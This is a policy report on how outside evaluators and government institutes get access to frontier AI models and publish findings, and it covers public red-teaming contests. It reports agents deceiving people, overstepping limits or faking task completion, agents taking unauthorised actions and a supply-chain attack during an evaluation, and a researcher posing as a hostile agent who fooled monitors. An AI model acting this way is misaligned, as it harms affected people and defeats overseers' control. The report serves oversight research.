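CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements. NIST said this was to match directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House's AI Action Plan (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). In May 2026 CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

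Developers often give CAISI access to versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This access is valuable because when an ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked once, not whether the model could have given correct instructions. If it could, someone who later found a way around the safeguard would be able to get them.

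The May agreements also let staff from other federal agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists. The evaluators Edwards mentions all work for the government. A contractor such as SecureBio might handle some of the same models, but it already works directly for developers, so it doesn't need to go through CAISI.

AISI has gained access one company at a time. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and its May 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Some of this access goes beyond finished models. In November 2025 AISI reported on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 it reported on its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use on their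 own AI agents.

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. METR also has official ties, including membership of California's Cybersecurity Task Force, but its model access seems to come from developers, whom it credits with providing access and tokens.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. It labels 12 as partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, and had no company involvement.

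Official ties could still help in ways that such a list would not show. A developer that has already set up secure testing for AISI may find it easier to give a nonprofit access, and an official's recommendation might speed up the process. The clearest evidence would be a case in which METR got access to a model only because an institute asked for it, but no such case is publicly known.

### Joint and parallel tests

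OpenAI's models are a good place to look for cooperation, because AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo have all tested them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two evaluators' newest arrangements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR.

| Tester | Subject and date | Access and time |
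|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI's predecessor, jointly | The o1 model, December 2024 | The model before release |
| AISI | Whether GPT-6 Astra attacks software supply chains without permission, September 2026 | Simulations |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model before release |
| METR and Redwood Research, jointly | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, October 2026 | Three weeks of attacks on the monitoring system |
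| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, planned in November 2026 | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records |
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, from November 2026 | Six staff inside OpenAI for four months |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, from December 2026 | Six weeks on site with a handful of models, at least one of them internal |

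The institutes have worked more closely with each other than with the nonprofits. AISI and the predecessor of CAISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. In 2026 the two institutes examined the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. METR and Apollo also tested o1, but each had its own arrangement with OpenAI.

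Parallel tests have the advantage that a mistake in one does not automatically carry over to another, but their results can be hard to compare. AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes both how capable they look and how fast progress appears to be. For example, if METR stopped an agent after two million tokens and AISI let the same agent use fifty million, METR might report that the agent failed to break into a network and AISI that it succeeded, even though neither had made a mistake.

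AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, jointly found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tests. This kind of cooperation gives an outside evaluator a larger role in developing the method than it has when an institute buys a finished test. It does not necessarily give the evaluator access to models it lacked before.

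The institutes and nonprofits also do some of the same work separately. For example, METR and AISI have each attacked the monitors that companies use on their own agents. A joint exercise would have saved the developers some trouble, but if monitors are as important as METR and AISI think, having two teams look for different weaknesses is probably worth the extra work.

### Shared tools and methods

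Governments have given evaluators much more software than model access. AISI released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, as open-source software in spring 2024. An evaluation written in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them, and a scorer that grades the results. The tasks can be single questions or long jobs in which an agent uses tools on a computer.

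In November 2024, AISI released dozens of ready-made evaluations for Inspect. In August 2025, it added a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to stop them from affecting anything outside the test. Its Inspect Scout tool helps evaluators analyse transcripts of what agents did.

Because Inspect is open source, an evaluator can use it without a contract and keep its copy if it falls out with AISI. Relying on Inspect therefore makes an evaluator less dependent than relying on a grant or access to a model. AISI still has a lot of influence over Inspect's development, so an evaluator that wants something different may have to build it itself.

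METR also contributed the Task Standard, an early format for packaging agent tasks so that different organisations could run them. Each task came with code to set up a virtual computer, give the agent its instructions and score the result. METR later moved much of its work to Inspect, software made by a government institute. In spring 2026 METR released Hawk, a platform that runs Inspect evaluations at large scale in the cloud. METR says Hawk's users include "at least one government unit".

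METR's best-known method is the time horizon, which measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then runs an agent on many tasks and fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The basic curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If an agent has a horizon of four hours and k is 1, its chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task (1 ÷ 1.25) and 20% on a 16-hour task (1 ÷ 5). The horizon does not measure how long the agent takes, which could be a few minutes.

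AISI uses a measure similar to METR's for cyber tasks. It found that, on a narrow set of tasks, the length of the tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded earlier trends. This gives METR's approach some support from a different field. But a time horizon depends on which tasks the evaluator chooses, so METR and AISI can get very different numbers from the same formula. For example, an agent with a ten-hour horizon on programming tasks might have a much shorter one on cyberattacks.

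CAISI's March 2026 research agreement with OpenMined could eventually do more for access. The two are developing ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, because both sides of a test may have secrets. A developer does not want outsiders to copy its model, and a government does not want a developer to see classified test questions, partly because the developer could train the model to answer them.

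One general approach is to run the test on a secured computer that neither side fully controls, so that the evaluator never receives the model and the developer never sees the questions. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions, both encrypted. The hardware decrypts them only inside a protected area, runs the test and releases the type of result both sides agreed on, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly.

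Nonprofits might benefit from this even more than governments, because a small organisation finds it harder to convince a developer that it can protect a valuable model. But it would not suit some tests. An evaluator investigating deception may need to read the model's full reasoning and change the test midway, and a system that releases only a score would prevent both. A developer that simply doesn't want to be tested could also refuse to use the computer.

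### Who ran the models in the international tests

The international network of state institutes has published three joint testing exercises. If sharing a test meant sharing access, it would be visible there. Adan and colleagues recorded whether each of the network's ten member institutes led the work, designed new parts of it or contributed only language work and analysis, and whether it ran any models.

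The first joint testing exercise, in November 2024, was a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, covered ten languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber risks, and the United States did not take part.

| Institute | Recorded role in the second exercise | Recorded role in the third exercise |
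|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Led and ran models | Language work and analysis |
| Australia | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
| France | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
| Korea | Language work and analysis | Designed new parts and ran models |
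| EU AI Office | Discussion and analysis | Ran models and analysed results |
| Kenya | Language work and analysis | Designed new parts |
| Canada | Language work and analysis | Language work and analysis |
| United States | Analysis | Did not take part |

The leaders of each exercise ran models. Other members did so less often, but the share of participants running models grew from four of ten in the second exercise to six of nine in the third. The pilot's report names only its three leaders, so it is unclear what the other members did.

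In the second exercise, Singapore collected answers from the models, and staff at Kenya's institute labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section analysing them. In the third exercise, four institutes other than the leaders made substantial contributions to the design. Kenya's institute, one of the four, wrote ten tasks on fraud and phishing, but it was the only one of them with no record of running a model.

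This division of work may have affected the quality of the results. In the third exercise, the AI models that graded the answers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could recognise mistakes in Kiswahili, but Singapore supplied the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors, and automated graders often struggle with languages with less training data.

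The researchers want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring. Kenya, for example, might run its fraud tasks itself, check the automated scores against scores from Kiswahili speakers, and repeat the test when a new model comes out.

The exercises are weak evidence about access to unreleased models, because some of them used models that were free to download. These included Llama 3.1 405B and the two models in the multilingual tests, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Kenya's institute could have run these models without anyone's permission if it had the computing power. An unreleased model would have been much harder to share, since each extra institute would have needed the developer's consent and a secure place to work. The exercises are better seen as practice in designing and scoring tests together.

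### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got unusually deep access to four developers in early 2026 without going through a government. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

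METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them).

METR studied capabilities using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

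METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

The best evidence about opportunity came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A current model has to do most of its difficult thinking in writing, so the same attack would be very hard for it to hide.

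METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change as models improved and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

These results required different access from pre-deployment testing. An institute with a copy of a new model can measure how well the model hacks, but it can't tell from the model alone whether the company's monitors cover all its agents or whether staff ignore the alerts. METR assessed the company as well as the model. This approach suits risks that arise before a model's release or that never involve the public version.

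The weakness was that any company could leave during the pilot without METR telling the public. METR says it offered this option because its work depends on good relationships with companies. The same concern influenced some of its smaller decisions, such as objecting to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. An institute under a voluntary agreement could face similar pressure, but METR had no alternative if a company left.

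### From testing models to working inside companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in showed the limits of testing a finished model, because the incident arose much earlier in development and tests on the final version could not have caught it. External testers have often had little time even with the final version. The time they get before release ranges from less than a week to more than 20 working days.

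The more ambitious approach is to place evaluators inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. In an open letter on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed calls for embedded evaluators from the leaders of five companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

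The letter's signatories want evaluators to see what a company's senior risk staff can see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. Evaluators would have access to internal systems, data and offices, and could talk privately with staff. The signatories also want evaluators to have funding that continues even if their conclusions are unwelcome.

The government's role is hard to separate from the companies' own decisions. Altman made his promise more than two weeks before the White House accord of 29 September, so the accord cannot have prompted it. But both companies later linked their programmes to the accord, which calls only for an outside auditor. A company could therefore satisfy the accord while giving evaluators much less than its chief executive promised.

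### What the companies have delivered

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI was more cautious. Ten days after Altman's promise, it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

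The evaluators get extensive but not unrestricted access to the company. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised relevant training data, saved versions of models, conversations with researchers and records of suspicious behaviour.

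Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce and OpenAI expect a fuller assessment in early 2027.

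Goodfire's researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for the company. The work may well be useful, but a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI is managing its risks will probably learn more from Apollo or METR.

Apollo will have much more time than evaluators had in earlier exercises. If its six staff work full-time for four months, they will spend about 104 person-weeks at OpenAI. That is about 17 times the six person-weeks that METR and Redwood researchers spent there in total when they tested OpenAI's monitors, although Apollo is also trying to answer broader questions.

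NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had pledged. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes the pilot will lead to something better. Both the criticism and the praise seem fair, because OpenAI has offered outside evaluators more access than they usually get but less than Altman said it would.

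### Whether a government tie would help

Although CAISI is a government body, IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists it with Apollo and METR among evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. If CAISI cannot get enough access for its own testing, it has little to offer an outside partner.

A government might be better at protecting a model once it has one. This could matter to developers because any organisation that holds valuable models or confidential information is a target for hackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

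But AISI has also had security problems. During what it called a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI has since tightened the security of its testing systems. A developer could reasonably press both AISI and METR about their security before handing over a powerful model, or prefer to have their staff test it at the developer's offices.

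Government ties could help evaluators most by making their access harder to withdraw. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with banking because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report, while a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff or distance from Anthropic to act as a check on it.

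The strongest of these objections is that developers can revoke access. The current government agreements do not resolve this because they are voluntary too. A law could require developers to give an approved evaluator access for a fixed term and forbid them from revoking it because of the evaluator's findings. This would give METR or Apollo a guarantee of access that they have not been able to negotiate themselves.

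## Who decides what is published

An evaluator that gets access to a model may still be unable to publish its findings. Who can block publication depends mostly on whose permission the evaluator needed to do the work.

| Route | Who can hold a finding back | What usually becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator tests a downloadable model alone | The evaluator | A report with the evaluator's own omissions |
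| An evaluator uses a developer's private access | The developer, under the contract, as well as the evaluator | A report with redactions |
| An institute tests a model | Officials, and possibly the developer | Results for a named model, pooled trends or nothing |
| An evaluator works for an institute | The institute and whoever controls it, under the contract | Sometimes only the contract notice |

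METR needed no company's consent for its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models. It had much less freedom with its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, and redactions removed most of that assessment's best evidence. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, usually under contracts the public cannot read.

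Work done for an institute has the smallest public record. The public documents on AISI's contracts with Apollo and SaferAI do not make clear whether either supplier may publish its work. NIST also has an unreleased red-teaming report.

Developers can also publish findings in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outside organisations, or roughly two per card. The mapping can include only what companies, evaluators and funders disclose, so it doesn't show how much work outsiders did in total.

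Developers often see the findings first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), AISI and Apollo both tested early versions of an Anthropic model. Outside testers gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, and Anthropic's staff tried to reproduce these findings and compared them with the company's own. Anthropic helped keep the tests private by using settings that stopped its systems from storing the testers' content.

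### METR's confidentiality rules

METR restricts what its staff can say even when no developer has asked it to. In its February 2026 account of its confidentiality policy, METR describes six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover subjects such as access to unreleased models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. Staff label documents and chat channels with their level, and nobody can share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

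The strictest rules protect unreleased models. When a developer gives METR access to one, METR generates an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call the company "playful-panda lab" even when everyone present knows which company it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model or read its answers. They work in a secret copy of METR's code, so their colleagues may not know which developer's model the team is testing.

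METR's policy also covers less obvious leaks. It warns staff against confirming even that they lack access to a model, because if they always did so when they had none, a refusal to answer would reveal that they had access. It also warns them about meeting titles on room displays and bets on prediction markets. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock conversations.

When METR staff comment on developers, they may use only public information and must make clear that they are doing so. They can make specific points, for example that one developer's model did better than another's on METR's autonomy tasks, or that a developer's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Except in official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer is close to a certain capability.

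These rules are sensible for an organisation that sees several competitors' secrets, but they mean that the people who know the most about a developer are among the least free to criticise it. If a METR researcher sees staff at a developer ignore alerts about a misbehaving agent, she cannot mention it at a conference, and the public will hear of it only if it appears in an official report, which the developer may be able to redact. METR can't loosen a contract by itself, but it could loosen these rules. It has also published parts of the policy, so outsiders at least know not to treat its staff's silence as approval.

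### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes some results about named models, including its tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and of whether GPT-6 Astra attacks software supply chains without permission. It also publishes research that combines results from many models, but readers learn much less about any one developer from it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on two years of research covering more than 30 frontier systems. AISI says the report illustrates broad trends and is not meant to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It found, for example, that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Many of the report's charts show the best score any model had achieved by each date.

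A chart that shows only the best score so far leaves out most of the models. If one model scores 50% in March, a second scores 30% in April and a third scores 55% in May, the line goes from 50% to 55% and omits the second model. Such a chart is adequate for a minister who wants to know how fast hacking ability is improving, because the most capable model determines the level of danger.

Reports on safeguards should distinguish between models, because criminals can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months apart. AISI's executive summary names neither model, though a hospital or bank choosing between them would want to know which was which.

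AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Some of what it learns is for officials, since its mission is to "equip governments" with an understanding of how safe these systems are, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Pooling results probably also helps AISI keep its voluntary access, because developers have little reason to object to a chart that doesn't name them. AISI could show how much it leaves out by listing every model it has tested, with dates, even if it kept the results private.

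### CAISI's reports on Chinese and American models

The Office of Senator Budd praised CAISI for publicly comparing the abilities of leading Chinese models with those of American ones and for publishing research on security vulnerabilities. The abilities of unreleased American models mostly stay private, so CAISI may report more fully on Chinese models.

CAISI's best-known evaluations fit that suspicion but are too few to confirm it. In late 2024, its predecessor and AISI tested two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two best-known evaluations since the institute took the name CAISI in June 2025 were both of Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, the second of them jointly with AISI. This list is not complete, and one or two more reports on American models would change the pattern.

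A full count would also need to separate reports about American models from reports that use them only for comparison. If CAISI compares DeepSeek with an American model on a hacking test, readers learn both scores, but not whether the American model deceives its users or how easily its safeguards fail, unless CAISI chose to test those things too.

The unpublished work matters more than these four examples. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so even if it had published ten, more than three-quarters would be unpublished. Some of the evaluations were of unreleased models, and CAISI's known access agreements are all with American companies, so the private evaluations probably focus more on American models than the public ones do.

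This difference may come from access rather than political bias, because CAISI needs a developer's cooperation only for the unreleased models. Its reporting on American models that anyone can download would be a good test. If CAISI publishes as much about those models' faults as about DeepSeek's, access is the likely explanation; otherwise, political bias becomes more plausible.

The problem became much larger in June 2026, when CAISI was no longer publishing reports on anyone's models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI resume publishing, according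 to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He appealed to America's competitive edge, since the pause also deprived the public of findings about Chinese models.

The pause outlasted the first stage of the order, which gave agencies 60 days for much of the work. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre was still not publishing its research. By then CAISI had a new official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Members of Congress had been asking for an explanation since August.

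### The American testing framework

The White House has also not released its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, which it finished at the start of August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework applies to what the executive order calls "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates after consulting other officials, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

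The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, complains that the administration had not disclosed which companies were participating or the legal basis for the process. The government soon produced 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by the speed but wrote that the records revealed the framework "very partly".

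Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the most important documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the index that came with the refusal, which lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- a seven-page document from 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
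- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a covered model before release.

The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal deliberations as reasons for withholding the framework itself. It withheld the messages partly because they contained confidential commercial information. It also said it could not release any part of the 60 pages separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

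Evaluators outside the process therefore can't tell what the government tests for, whether its methods are sound, or whether any of the trusted partners is an independent evaluator. The government says it drew the partners from companies' confidential customer lists, which suggests that most are businesses that use the models. If so, customers get early access while most specialists in finding a model's faults have to wait.

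### Publishing from inside a developer

Embedded evaluators have better access than most outsiders, but they write up their findings with the developer close by. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators to disclose their methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the arrangement, and asks companies to actively help them do so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

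A fixed publication schedule limits how long a developer can delay bad news. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is reasonable if a report would show hackers how to get into its systems. But a developer could keep asking for more time, and after six months the finding might describe a model that few people still use. With quarterly reports, the evaluator could disclose on schedule that it had found a serious problem and publish the technical details later.

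Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify in public reports. This makes omissions easier to spot. If a developer publishes four claims in advance and the evaluator's report covers only three, readers can ask about the fourth. But a developer may choose claims it expects evaluators to verify, so evaluators also need the right to report on problems the claims don't cover.

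Brundage and colleagues accept that different readers will get different versions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted copy. The company would be allowed to correct factual errors but not to put undue pressure on the conclusions. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. A developer that objects to the phrase "staff ignored the alerts" may be correcting an error or may just want gentler wording.

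Others doubt that the present arrangements are enough. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that evaluators' access to companies is not itself evidence, and asks how to ensure that it produces useful results.

The Brookings argument is right, but easy to forget when companies compete to announce how many evaluators they have let in. If six evaluators spend four months at a developer and then publish one sentence saying they found no major problems, readers know that the evaluators had access, but not which records they read, what would have counted as a major problem, or how likely they were to notice one. A team that spent two weeks on a narrower question and published its methods, its failed attempts and the requests the developer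 refused might have given the public more evidence.

### The case for secrecy, and how to check secret findings

Evaluators and governments have good reasons to keep some things secret, including classified knowledge of weapons and test questions that a developer could train on. A report that explains exactly how to get past a model's safeguards also helps criminals until the developer fixes the weakness. The US government claims that unauthorised disclosure of its framework could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

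Outsiders cannot check an unpublished finding. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative result. Honest mistakes, such as stopping an agent too early, are also harder to catch. An outside researcher who saw the time limit could point out the mistake, but a minister who sees only the words "low risk" probably could not.

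Most of the security reasons for secrecy apply to the content of a test or the details of an attack. They are weaker reasons to hide which model an institute tested, when, how much computing power it allowed and whether it found a serious problem. An institute could publish those facts immediately and the details after the developer had fixed the problem. It could also give a second team with security clearance everything needed to repeat the most sensitive tests, then publish whether the two teams agreed.

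Even this limited disclosure carries risks. If an institute announces that an unreleased model is dangerously good at finding software flaws, foreign spies will try harder to steal it. That is a reason to delay disclosure in a few cases, but it does little to justify a general halt to CAISI's reports. Keeping the whole framework secret is also hard to defend. Seven pages on a voluntary procedure may include something an enemy could use, but it would be surprising if every paragraph did, and a judge could read them and decide which parts do.

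### Whether companies respond to what evaluators publish

Publication does the most good if it leads somebody to fix the problem. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that this happens in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026). They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

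The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

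Companies had given no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action.

Casper and colleagues could count only public responses, so the 86% may include problems that companies fixed without announcing it or without crediting the evaluator. Such fixes could be common, since testers often share findings with developers before release. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. There is no public evidence of whether the true share is closer to 57% or 14%.

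The result also depends on judgement about what counts as significant and what response is proportionate. Casper also has a position in the debate, having contributed to both Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposal and *Embedded Assessments*. The Belfer study similarly concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the fixes. Setting the risk criteria in advance makes it less likely that his position affected the count, but does not rule it out.

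Even with these limits, the study is a good reason to want more than publication. Developers could reply publicly to each serious finding within, say, 60 days, stating whether they accept it and what they have changed. The evaluator could then repeat the test. Replying would be little extra burden for a developer that had already quietly fixed the fault.

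## Public red-teaming challenges run with governments

In a public red-teaming challenge, hundreds or thousands of people try to make AI systems break their rules, usually for prizes. Governments have helped run these contests since 2023. Developers supply the models, and a nonprofit or company supplies the website where people attack them. Governments have contributed money, judges and a name that attracts participants. Their main partners have been Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, and Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing.

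### How a contest works

The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in spring 2025, are fairly typical. Anyone could sign up, with one account each. Participants attacked AI agents by chatting with them, and had to write every attack by hand. Gray Swan hid the names of the agents' makers, and anyone who tried to identify a model risked disqualification. Each agent had a fictional job, simulated tools and a list of things it must not do, such as disclose another patient's medical records.

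When an attack seemed to work, the participant submitted it and an AI judge gave an instant verdict. A participant who disagreed could appeal to a human expert from a government institute. New tasks appeared every week for four weeks.

Half of the $171,800 in prizes went to the people who broke the most models on the most tasks. Another $45,000 was for successful attacks in general, $25,800 was for being first to break a model on a whole set of tasks, and $5,000 was for beginners. The remaining $10,000 went to people who found models refusing harmless requests, since a model that stays safe by refusing everything isn't useful.

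Participants could score only once for each combination of model and task, so they had no reason to repeat a successful attack. The top five all finished with 924 of the 968 possible combinations, apparently all they could break, and were ranked by speed.

### DEF CON, 2023

The first big contest took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House described it as the first public event of its kind (Mislove, 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). Humane Intelligence organised it with SeedAI, a nonprofit, and AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models, and Scale AI built the platform.

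The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt as many of the 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to invent a sea. The White House and the National Science Foundation supported the event, and the organisers built the challenges around the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Nvidia, which had a model in the contest, donated the prizes, three graphics cards worth about $4,500 each.

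Participants found it easier to make the chatbots say false things than to make them break their rules. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for made-up geography and 45% for legal misinformation. These are shares of the 2,702 attempts that people chose to submit, so they don't measure how often the chatbots make such errors in general.

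The organisers published a report and a dataset in 2024, but neither shows which developer's model did worst. The dataset did not label answers by company, and some companies entered research models with little safety training while others entered whole systems with extra safeguards. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's summary, which says the analysis was independent. However, some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, which both had models in the contest, and every partner could review the draft.

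CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the next DEF CON contest, held in 2024, "less flashy and more procedural". Participants attacked a single, openly named model from the Allen Institute for AI and could submit flaws through AISI's Inspect software, as the winner recalled in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

### NIST's exercise and the missing report

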